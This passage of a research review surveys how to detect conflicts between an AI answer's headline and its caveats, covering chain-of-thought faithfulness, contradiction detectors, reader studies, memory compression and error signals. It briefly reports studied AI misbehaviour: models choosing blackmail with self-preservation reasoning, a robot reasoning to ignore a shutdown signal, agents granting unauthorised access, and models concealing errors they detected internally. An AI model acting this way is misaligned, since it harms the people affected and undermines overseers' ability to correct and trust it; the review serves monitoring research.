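They tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and one of common-sense questions. Changing a question's tokens kept the right answer but introduced faulty reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly, depending on the model. Changing the question's numerical representation instead did so in 5.8% to 15.2%.

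The answers were less robust than the paper's title suggests, since the token changes also made 30% to 50% of the previously right answers wrong. Much of the effect may come from adding nonsense of any kind. In one comparison, random insertions alone produced a right answer with faulty reasoning in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

One example closely resembles a headline–caveat conflict. The question gave three people 9, 5 and 2 balloons, with some nonsense mixed in. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 16, but then counted a piece of the nonsense as a fourth person with two balloons and reached 18. It also wrote that the answer given was 16 while its own calculation gave 18. The text after the answer therefore contradicted it instead of defending it. Because the prompt required the answer to come first, the experiment can't show whether the models would otherwise have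 settled on an answer early.

### Why these tests may fail on natural cases

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) told seven open models to justify supplied answers to mathematics problems, then trained probes to distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions. The probes did better than chance for every model. However, a model that rationalizes on request may differ from one that does so unprompted.

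They then applied such probes to traces that people had labelled for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of unfaithful reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B's traces, the average AUC was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.56 for right ones, neither significantly better than chance. Probes did somewhat better when they were trained on more natural examples, in which a model switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Their average AUC was 0.62 on Llama's wrong answers, but only 0.48 on a Qwen model's.

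A common behavioural test removes one reasoning step at a time and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Its AUC against the human labels was 0.35, worse than guessing, so larger changes tended to accompany unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalization may depend heavily on its exact steps.

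Other tests with known answers also gave discouraging results. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gave models false facts, mostly through the prompt, so that two versions of a model would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both would deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it had been told the capital was Berlin and the other because it had been told London. A good measure should score the explanation that matches the version under test higher, but all seven measures often did no better than random choice. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) used tasks whose outputs reveal the necessary intermediate steps. Across 3,066 traces from ten models, the best measure of whole traces reached an AUC of 0.70, and it did not transfer between settings.

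### Why one transcript is seldom enough

The reply about the peace lily would read the same whether the model had recalled the recommendation or failed to think through what the toxicity meant for the cat. The causes can also combine, as when a model recalls a wrong answer and then defends it. A second run may also give a different answer. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong at first but right after a hint. When they ran the model again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so the first failure often didn't mean that the model needed the hint.

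A plausible reason in the text may also have had little effect on the decision. In the blackmail scenarios, some traces contained sentences about the model's own survival, but Macar and colleagues found that removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail.

The answer may not go wrong at any particular sentence. The same researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more likely and, for each, chose one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish from each point 100 times. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when there was a hint.

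## How well can software and readers detect the conflict?

No published detector seems to specifically target conflicts between a model's conclusion and its caveats. However, researchers have tested most of the components of such a detector on repeated answers, long documents and reasoning traces. In those tests, software detects explicit contradictions fairly well but implied ones poorly. Human readers also often miss contradictions.

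### A detector in six steps

A program could apply the four-step test to large numbers of answers, with a language model doing most of the reading. The work breaks down into six steps, each with its own likely error:

1. Extract the headline, with any conditions the user gave. For the grant answer, that is "A bakery with four staff should apply this week." The program may pick the opening sentence when the real recommendation comes last, or drop a condition.
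2. Split the rest of the answer into separate claims. A short caveat may disappear, or lose the context that gives it meaning. "The rule covers foot passengers" is no use to a judge that doesn't know about the ferry.
3. Pair each claim with the headline. This misses conflicts that depend on two claims together. If the headline is "Take the 9.40 train", neither the arrival time nor the check-in deadline refutes it alone.
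4. Judge whether the claim, if true, would defeat the headline. The program may mistake ordinary uncertainty for a refutation, or miss a refutation that depends on what the user wants.
5. Check whether the answer withdraws either statement. The program may miss an indirect correction, or treat a mere acknowledgement as a withdrawal.
6. Report both passages word for word, so that a person can check them. The program may quote only one side, or the wrong sentence.

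If each of the detector's six steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, it catches only about 74% of conflicts (0.95⁶).

Some published prompts would cause such errors if a developer reused them for this purpose. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which concerns mental-health chatbots, uses one prompt to extract five to 15 factual statements from a response and another to look for contradictions among them. The first prompt excludes opinions and instructions to the user. That is sensible for checking facts, but it would discard the headline, "Apply for the Harrow Valley Small Business Grant". The limit of 15 statements could also cut off a caveat at the end of a long answer.

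*AbductionBench* (2026) provides a useful template for the withdrawal check in its prompt for judging reasoning traces. The judge marks a step only if a later step contradicts it and the model never goes back to acknowledge or resolve the contradiction. This rule is too lenient for advice, which can acknowledge a problem without withdrawing anything, as in "Admittedly, the scheme has closed, but apply anyway."

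Wang and colleagues set stricter criteria for their benchmark of visible answers. Their judge must find two specific passages that cannot both be true and confirm that the answer still presents both as valid. An answer that offers one of them as an alternative doesn't count. Even with these criteria, which are close to the right ones, only about half of the judge's flags were correct.

The fourth step is probably the hardest. *RankJudge* (2026) generates test conversations for judge models. In one type of flaw it includes, the assistant contradicts an earlier turn by shifting a qualifier, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". Its instructions require different wording each time, so that a judge can't find the contradiction by matching words.

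### Sampling a second sentence

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) presents an influential early method that avoids much of this difficulty. A model first writes an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing. For each sentence, a small program extracts a fact in three parts, such as "he; was born; on August 15, 1955", and removes the last part. The model is then given the text before that sentence and writes a new sentence to fill the gap. A second model, the analyser, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no.

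In one example, ChatGPT gave a computer scientist's birth date as August 15, 1955 on the first pass and his birth year as 1960 on the second. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so both were wrong.

The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Detection depended heavily on the analyser. On ChatGPT's text, the scores were:

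| Analyser | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% |

These models are long out of date, but their pattern of errors is still useful to know. The weaker analysers were usually right when they flagged a conflict, but they missed most conflicts.

The contradiction rates measure how much a model's statements vary when it writes the same part of a text again. They don't show how often an answer contradicts itself, because the second sentence never appears in the answer. A reader of the scientist's description would see one birth date and no sign that it might be wrong.

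If someone ran this method on the grant answer, the model would rewrite the sentence about the closing date and might well repeat that the scheme had closed. The method would then report no contradiction, because it never compares that sentence with the advice. Mündler and colleagues explicitly leave contradictions between different parts of a text to future work. Their analyser's task was also easier than detecting a conflict between a headline and a caveat, because it received two short sentences about the same fact, already paired.

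### Contradictions in long documents

Finding two contradictory passages in a finished text is harder. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, built a test set from news articles, stories and Wikipedia entries. They used GPT-4 to write one contradiction into each of 449 documents, had human annotators check them, and added 442 documents with no contradiction.

Two later studies used the same documents. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting GPT-4o and a Llama model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The table shows some of the results. GPT-4's result in the second column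 is derived from the published precision and recall.

| Model and prompt | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, yes or no | 8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, verdict with evidence | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, verdict with evidence | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, then a review of its own verdict | 67% | 14% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 55% | 5% |
| gpt-6-sol, verdict with probabilities | 69% | 13% |

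Most of the increase from GPT-4's 39% to GPT-4o's 76% comes from GPT-4o flagging more documents of both kinds, including 40% of the consistent ones. Averaging the share of contradictory documents flagged and the share of consistent documents passed gives 67% for GPT-4 and 68% for GPT-4o.

Asking GPT-4o to review its verdict helped much more, and it brought the older model almost level with gpt-6-sol. The prompts differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of models. gpt-6-sol had to give its verdict without an explanation, and it might do better with a different prompt, since Mündler and colleagues found that their analyser did best when it explained first.

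A correct flag also doesn't mean that the model found the contradiction. Tan and colleagues separate the two with a simple identity:

share located = share flagged × share located among those flagged

For GPT-4o's direct verdicts this is 0.763 × 0.703, or 53.6%. Even that is too high, because the model gets credit for quoting the sentence altered for the dataset without quoting the sentence it contradicts, which the detector's sixth step requires.

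To find more of the evidence, Tan and colleagues tried a method they call redact-and-retry. They delete the sentences the model has flagged, give it the shortened document, and repeat until it finds nothing more. This raised the share of evidence located to 63.4%, but the model quoted 6.4 sentences per document on average, up from 2.1. A final call that filtered the list cut this to 2.3 sentences but lowered the share located to 57.1%, only a little better than asking once.

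The filter received the list of flagged sentences without the document. When it could return an empty list, it sometimes reversed the model's original verdict, and 53% of those reversals made a correct verdict wrong. A detector that checks a headline and a caveat out of context runs the same risk.

### Which contradictions software misses

In the 2023 results, GPT-4 found contradictions more often when their parts were farther apart. When it was told that a document contained a contradiction and could offer five sentences as evidence, it found 89.0% of contradictions whose parts were more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of closer ones, and 50.7% of those within a single sentence. The length of the document made no clear difference. These results don't support the idea that a caveat at the end of a long answer is harder to connect to a headline at the top.

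Li and colleagues think the kind of contradiction explains this better than the distance. GPT-4 found 87.7% of contradictions about numbers and 85.1% of plain negations, but only 50.0% of contradictions about a person's emotions or mood. Contradictions of this last kind were more common in stories.

The October study points to another factor, which matters more for headline–caveat conflicts: whether the original sentence stays in the text. In ContraDoc, 178 documents keep the original sentence and add one that contradicts it, so the text might state that a woman gave her kidney to a stranger and also that she gave it to a close friend. In the other 271, the new sentence replaces the original, so it conflicts only with what the rest of the document states or implies.

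| Judge | Inserted contradictions caught | Replacements caught |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 93% | 53% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 91% | 32% |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 84% | 29% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73% | 25% |

A conflict between a headline and its caveat resembles an insertion because both parts are in the text. But advice and the caveat that invalidates it often clash only by implication, as in the grant answer, which makes the conflict more like a replacement. A detector built on gpt-6-sol would probably catch between half and nine-tenths of such cases, depending on how much the reader has to infer.

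The same study tested gpt-6-sol as a judge of step-by-step reasoning, using 89 chains that people had marked as clearly contradictory and 666 that they had not. The model missed 63% of the contradictory ones. The marking scheme also counted some incoherent reasoning, so not all 89 were strict contradictions. Still, the model did well only on school arithmetic and was close to chance on some other sources.

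A developer can't rely on sending only the uncertain verdicts to a person. Averaged over five types of error, including contradictions, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its mistakes with a stated confidence of at least 90%. For contradictions, no tested combination of three decision models beat the best one alone, probably because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

The decision models are cheaper. The Perplexity model cost about 1.6 cents per thousand items in the contradiction test, compared with about $2.70 for gpt-6-sol.

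### Why false flags matter so much

Half the documents in ContraDoc contain a contradiction, and ordinary answers are nothing like that. If a share p of answers contains a conflict, and a detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the rest, then

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 1% of answers contained a conflict, gpt-6-sol's rates from the ContraDoc test would produce 69 correct flags and about 1,290 false ones in 10,000 answers, so only one flag in 20 would be right. For the Perplexity model, one flag in ten would be right, even though it catches fewer contradictions. Cloudflare's decision model caught only 27% of the contradictory documents but falsely flagged about 1% of the consistent ones, so about one in five of its flags would be right.

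This calculation is pessimistic because the documents average about 37 sentences, and a detector that compares each claim only with the headline has far fewer chances to find a false contradiction than one that searches for any contradiction. But as long as conflicts are rare, a developer should care more about lowering the rate of false flags than about catching the last few conflicts. A second check on the flagged answers, perhaps by a person, would take little work because there would be relatively few of them.

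### A scanner for reasoning traces

Reasoning Consistency Scanning (Santano, July 2026) is the most fully described detector for a related problem. It compares a model's reasoning trace with its answer, rather than a headline with its caveats. Santano designed it for transcripts of AI safety evaluations, in which researchers often treat the trace as evidence of why the model acted.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each transcript and answers a fixed list of questions about it. It assigns the first subtype that fits, or labels the transcript consistent if none does. It also reports its confidence, summarizes the reasoning and the answer, and describes any mismatch. The instructions exclude hedging and traces that consider several options before settling on one. Without such a rule, a scanner would flag almost any careful reasoning.

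To test it, Santano took transcripts that DeepSeek V4 Pro had produced in an evaluation of behaviours such as self-preservation and power-seeking, left some unchanged as consistent examples, and edited others by hand to make them inconsistent. In one of the edited transcripts, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages. Santano changed the answer so that the robot accepts the shutdown.

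The test set has 60 transcripts, of which 32 belong to one of the six subtypes, 15 are consistent, eight are "not applicable" and five are edge cases. The last column of the table gives the number of cases that best matches the published recall.

| Subtype | What the scanner looks for | Stated cases | Recall | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | Text that doesn't address the question | 4 | 0.80 | 5 |
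| Contradictory reasoning | A trace that argues in incompatible directions | 5 | 0 | Any |
| Apparent confusion | Incoherent text that reaches no conclusion | 4 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Reasoning reversal | A conclusion that differs from the answer | 7 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Reasoning abandonment | Specific considerations that the answer ignores | 7 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | Reasoning too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |

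The scanner's overall precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.71. Two cheaper judges did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.39, and it often failed to return a valid result.

The published recalls don't match the stated counts for four of the six subtypes. With seven cases, for example, recall can be 0.71 or 0.86 but not 0.75. Perhaps the scores include some of the edge cases under the subtype they most resemble, while the list of counts keeps them separate.

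The scanner's overall recall of 0.71 also seems too low. It labeled all 15 consistent transcripts correctly, and its precision for that label was 0.94, so only one other transcript passed as consistent. If the scanner let only one or two problem cases through, its recall should be well above 0.71. The lower figure would make more sense if a case counts as caught only when the subtype is also right, but the paper doesn't explain this.

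The scanner identified none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning. These are the closest in form to a text that contradicts itself, so a complete failure would be a bad sign for software meant to detect conflicts between a headline and its caveats. But the scanner may have noticed a problem in them and given it another label. Santano suggests that the edited examples may have been too subtle, or that whether reasoning contradicts itself is a matter of degree.

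The sample is small. If about 34 transcripts were inconsistent, a recall of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.83. All the transcripts also came from one model and one evaluation.

Reasoning abandonment is the subtype most relevant to the grant problem. A trace that mentions the closing date, followed by advice to apply, would fit it exactly. The recall of 0.62 for this subtype probably means that five of eight cases were detected.

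### Rates in real transcripts

Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from three models in several safety evaluations. The share it flagged as inconsistent ranged from 0% to 26.0%. The 0% comes from an evaluation with a single scenario, so it carries almost no information.

In an open-ended evaluation of moral reasoning, the rates were about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. They were generally higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. The 26.0% was Gemini's rate on questions about which stage of an AI system's development a text came from. On the same questions, DeepSeek's rate was 15.0% and gpt-oss-120b's was 7.0%.

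Few of these flags concern contradictions. The most common subtypes were perfunctory and absent reasoning. In one DeepSeek transcript, the reasoning trace was empty. Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning, which may make full reasoning look thin.

Two of the published examples show how much the verdict depends on the judge's interpretation. In the first, Gemini had to say where some computer build files came from. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini leaned towards "pretraining", then concluded that the question itself pointed to an evaluation, but it still answered "pretraining". It seems fair to call this a reversal, as far as anyone can tell from a summary.

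In the second, gpt-oss-120b considered whether to advise a space mission on faster drilling that might kill organisms. Its trace included the possibility of offering general ethical guidance but ended with a plan for a brief refusal, which it then gave. The scanner flagged this as abandonment with high confidence, though a person might well call it consistent. Santano doesn't report a human check of the flags on real transcripts, so these rates are better read as flag rates than as rates of real inconsistency.

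### What human readers notice

Human readers missed most of the contradictory documents in a ContraDoc test of 150 documents, half of them contradictory. They flagged 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and pointed to the right sentence in 20. GPT-4 flagged 30 of the same 75 and located the contradiction in 26. The readers also flagged ten of the 75 consistent documents. Only one person read each document, so individual skill or effort could have affected the result. The researchers suspect that people lose track of details in long texts.

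For chatbot answers, which are usually shorter, the best evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In an initial study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help, and those who noticed inconsistencies took them as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions. They saw fixed responses from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions.

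The researchers got their wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why the incorrect option was correct. Three of the 12 resulting explanations contradicted the answer they were supposed to support:

- Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- It claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
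- It claimed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

All three are headline–caveat conflicts in the full sense.

The table compares how participants responded to wrong answers. The figures for no explanation are averages of the published results with and without links to sources.

| Wrong answer given with | Responses | Agreed with Theta | Answered correctly |
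|---|---|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| An inconsistent explanation | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| No explanation | 616 | 73.2% | 26.8% |

An inconsistency lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 22 points, treating the responses as independent). It also slightly lowered participants' rating of how well Theta justified its answer, from 5.59 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale.

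The conflicts helped some readers. One participant worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%, and 19 mentioned disagreeing with Theta when it contradicted itself. But about 70% of participants' responses still followed the wrong answer, even though the refutation was on the screen, in a message from Theta of at most 180 words. Accuracy was only slightly higher than when Theta gave no explanation. The inconsistency seems mainly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, without making readers especially alert.

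The main weakness is that the evidence for the effect comes from three explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't create the inconsistencies or assign them at random, so they can't separate the effect of a contradiction from the effects of other features of the questions. People may have had better hunches about Brazil's population than about the other topics. A stronger experiment would use two versions of each answer, one with the refuting sentence and one without.

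None of the correct answers had an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether a false caveat would lead readers to reject a correct answer. Whether a conflict is a good sign of error is a separate question.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect inconsistencies and highlight them for readers, who can check two highlighted passages much more easily than they can search for them. Software also benefits from being given part of the answer. When the ContraDoc researchers gave GPT-4 one side of a contradiction and asked it to find the other, it succeeded in 77.2% of cases. A headline–caveat detector already has one side once it has extracted the headline correctly.

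### Why a detector must read the original answer

A detector also needs the text as the model wrote it. AI agents often work from a compressed memory of earlier conversations, and compression can remove the wording that a detector depends on.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into short stored facts. Kwon gave each product ten tentative remarks about a user's access rights, such as a mention that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote all ten as flat statements of fact. A control system that stored the conversation word for word rewrote none.

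The change in wording affected what agents did. With the flat statement in memory, agents built on five models gave unauthorised access in response to 81% of all requests. When the memory read "Alice is probably an admin", the rate was 0% to 40%, depending on the model. These are small, constructed scenarios, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect.

Other work suggests that the loss depends on the kind of text and on how the memory system works. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites a count in which 55% of memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost the signs of how well established a claim was, compared with 7% of entries based on business email. *AgentMemGate* (2026) studied users who described plans they hadn't carried out, such as one who was undecided between two pharmacies. A memory system with no safeguard stored such plans as current facts at every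 level of hedging, from strongly tentative to firmly scheduled. A check before storage held back all 76 plans that reached it.

These studies concern expressions of doubt, whereas "the scheme closed last month" is a plain fact that a memory system might keep. Compression could still mislead a detector in two ways. If the system stores "apply for the grant" but drops the closing date as a minor detail, the conflict disappears while the bad advice remains. If the original note was only "the scheme may have closed", the system could store "the scheme has closed" and create a conflict that the model never wrote.

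## How much does a detected conflict say about error?

A conflict shows that the conclusion or the caveat is wrong, but not which one. A monitor can therefore detect a conflict correctly and still be wrong to flag the conclusion as an error. The value of a flag depends largely on how much more often conflicts occur in answers with wrong conclusions than in answers with right ones.

### From a flag to a probability

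Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged answer has a wrong headline:

P(wrong | flag) = P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(flag | right) × P(right)]

P(wrong) is the share of all headlines that are wrong, and P(flag | wrong) is the share of those that the detector flags. The second share depends on both the answers and the detector:

P(flag | wrong) = c × d + (1 − c) × f

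Here c is the share of wrong-headline answers that contain a conflict, d is the share of conflicts that the detector catches, and f is the share of conflict-free answers that it flags. The formula for right-headline answers is the same except for the value of c.

In this invented example, a detector checks 1,000 answers, 100 of which have wrong headlines. Conflicts occur in 20% of the answers with wrong headlines and 2% of the others. The detector catches 70% of conflicts and flags 1% of conflict-free answers.

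| | Wrong headline | Right headline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Answers with a conflict | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Conflicts flagged | 14 | 12.6 | 26.6 |
| Conflict-free answers flagged | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| All flagged answers | 14.8 | 21.4 | 36.2 |

About 36 answers are flagged, and 41% of those have wrong headlines, roughly four times the rate among all answers. But the flags catch only 15% of the wrong headlines. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

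| Change | Answers flagged | Flags with a wrong headline | Wrong headlines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 41% | 15% |
| Detector catches every conflict | 48 | 44% | 21% |
| Detector flags 5% of conflict-free answers | 75 | 24% | 18% |
| Conflicts in 5% of right-headline answers | 55 | 27% | 15% |
| Conflicts in 40% of wrong-headline answers | 50 | 57% | 29% |
| 300 wrong headlines instead of 100 | 61 | 73% | 15% |

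The number of errors caught depends mostly on how often a wrong headline comes with a conflict. Even a perfect detector would catch only 20 of the 100 wrong headlines, because the other 80 answers contain no conflict. The conflict rate among right headlines affects how far a flag can be trusted about as much as the detector's false-flag rate does. A flag is also more likely to indicate an error on subjects where the model is often wrong.

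No one seems to have measured these two conflict rates in ordinary answers. The closest evidence comes from the image benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who compared visible faults in right and wrong answers of similar length. When the models answered without thinking first, about 86% of wrong answers and 56% of right ones among the longest sixth of answers had a fault. When they thought first, the figures were 52% and 22%.

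Faults were therefore 1.5 to 2.4 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, whereas conflicts are ten times as common in the invented example. These faults include leaked reasoning and repetition, which are probably weaker signs of error than a contradiction is. Still, a tenfold difference looks optimistic. If the ratio were 2.4 and conflicts still appeared in 20% of wrong-headline answers, only about 20% of flagged answers would have wrong headlines.

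More serious faults are better evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in one model's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects it considered fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. Since the model got 80% of its answers right, about 45% of all defects were in traces with right answers, compared with about 23% of fatal ones. A conflict detector might similarly be a better guide to error if it flagged only caveats that clearly defeat the conclusion.

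### Which half is right?

There is also no direct count of how often the caveat in a conflict is true. A caveat that contradicts the headline can be true only if the headline is wrong. In the example, the headline is wrong in 20 of the 38 conflicts, so the caveat is true in at most those 20, or 53%.

The real share could be much lower, because both halves of a conflict can be false. Mündler and colleagues found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of the contradictory pairs they got from ChatGPT. Many of those pairs concern details such as a birth date, where there are many possible wrong answers. If a scheme must be either open or closed, one of two opposing statements about it must be true. The pairs also came from separate attempts at the same sentence, so the 63.1% may not apply to conflicts within one answer.

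There is good evidence that a model can make false statements and still reach the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but led to the right answer. Seven of the errors were in supplementary claims, the category closest to a caveat. Eight were in passages that were only exploratory or that the model later repaired, and another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

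*ReasoningFlow* (2026) also reports that models don't use most of the erroneous steps in their traces to derive the final answer. All 24 traces had correct answers, so they can't show how often a false aside accompanies a wrong answer.

The order of two conflicting statements doesn't settle which one is wrong either. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. The author stopped the reasoning at several points to see what the model would answer. On 179 questions (14.9%), it would have given the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. When the author ran those questions again from the start, the same thing happened on 46.8% of them.

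The author calls this possible state "fragile correctness", but acknowledges that guessing could also explain the losses, since a model that keeps changing its guess will sometimes land on the right option and then leave it. The losses were more common on GPQA-Diamond (28.8%), which has four options per question, than on MMLU-Pro (12.2%), which has up to ten. Guessing would produce that difference, but GPQA-Diamond may also be harder. A commenter suggested continuing from the point where the model had the right answer, but the author replied that this wouldn't rule out guessing. The count also leaves out cases where further reasoning corrected a wrong answer, so it doesn't show that earlier statements deserve more trust.

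In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) looked at cases where Qwen3-8B's final answer differed from its answer at an earlier point in its reasoning where it seemed confident. They had the model choose between the two answers without labels, and reported its accuracy when exactly one was right. Their figures imply that the final answer was right in about 47% of these cases on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and about 63% on MMLU-Pro.

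The model itself was poor at choosing between its earlier and final answers when they disagreed. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of the disagreements on MuSR and 95.1% of those on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Its confidence in its wrong choices was also almost total.

These conflicts are between answers at different stages of reasoning, and a visible caveat may behave differently. But they are a good reason not to adopt a fixed rule such as "trust the caveat". Another reason is that when Li, Krishnan and Padman rewrote answers to match their traces, they spoiled more answers than they repaired.

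### How other error signals compare

A monitor could also look for errors without reading for contradictions at all. Researchers usually score such signals by their AUC, here a measure of how well they separate wrong answers from right ones. The invented conflict detector has an AUC of only 0.56:

AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.148 − 0.024)

The first decimal is the share of wrong headlines that are flagged, and the second is the share of right headlines that are flagged. The score is low because most wrong headlines aren't flagged, even though a headline is four times as likely to be wrong when it is flagged.

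**Agreement across samples.** A common method is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied how often this happens by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For each question with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, the measure was the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

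C = ∑ₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. If six samples are wrong, and four give 12 and two give 15, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.47. If all six give 12, C is 1.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model, C rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA-Diamond. Agreement was also a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. Excluding the mathematics set, the smaller model's AUC on the remaining four question sets was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without it. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%, so sampling several answers was still useful overall.

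Errors that a model repeats in every sample are the hardest to catch. Althoubi cites work by Hexiang Tan and others on detecting errors by measuring how much a model's samples differ in meaning. This measure had an AUC of 0.46, worse than guessing, on errors repeated in all 15 samples, and 0.88 on other errors.

**Asking again from the finished trace.** In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that takes less compute and comes closer to checking for an internal conflict. They keep the model's reasoning trace, remove its answer and have the model answer again. In their example, the trace correctly solves an equation to get 10, but the model answers 8, an intermediate value. When it answers again from the same trace, it answers 10.

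Across six models and five sets of mathematics problems, the two answers disagreed for 75.3% of wrong answers and 12.4% of right ones. This ratio of about six to one is nearly the same as for flags in the invented example. If 10% of answers were wrong, about 40% of the disagreements would be on wrong answers, but the test would catch 75% of all errors, compared with 15% in the example.

The 75% figure is probably too high for a single set of questions. The pooled rates correspond to an AUC of 0.81, but AUCs computed separately for each combination of model and question set averaged 0.75. Mixing easy and hard sets probably explains much of the difference.

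The full method adds token probabilities and training on answers already marked right or wrong. It had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for agreement across eight samples, and took about 2% longer than writing one answer. It could also rank the 7,485 answers where all eight samples agreed, which a vote can't do. Of these, 243 were wrong.

**Internal activations.** *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe of a three-billion-parameter model's internal state identified wrong traces with an AUC of 0.95. The model expressed almost equal confidence in its wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) and its right ones (4.87). But that AUC was the best result. Probes for four other models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on new problems.

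The researchers also compared the probe with a text classifier, using only the first step of the reasoning. The probe's AUC was 0.79 and the classifier's was 0.59. The researchers take this gap as evidence that models conceal errors they have internally detected. But the classifier used only word frequencies, so it could not recognise a contradiction or follow an argument. Its low score doesn't show that a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

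**Token-level uncertainty.** In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) predicted errors from how evenly a model spread its probability over possible next tokens in a single response. They used a different score, PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guesses score roughly the failure rate. On GPQA-Diamond, token uncertainty scored about 0.42 for the three models they tested, and agreement across 15 samples scored about 0.78. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, though each gain could be due to chance. The method needs token probabilities, which the Claude models did not expose at the time.

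The next table compares signals from two of these studies. Both used mathematics problems but with different models, so it is safer to compare signals within a column than across columns.

| Signal | What it needs | AUC, Yuan and colleagues | AUC, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | Five or eight full answers | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the model's own text | Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.67 |
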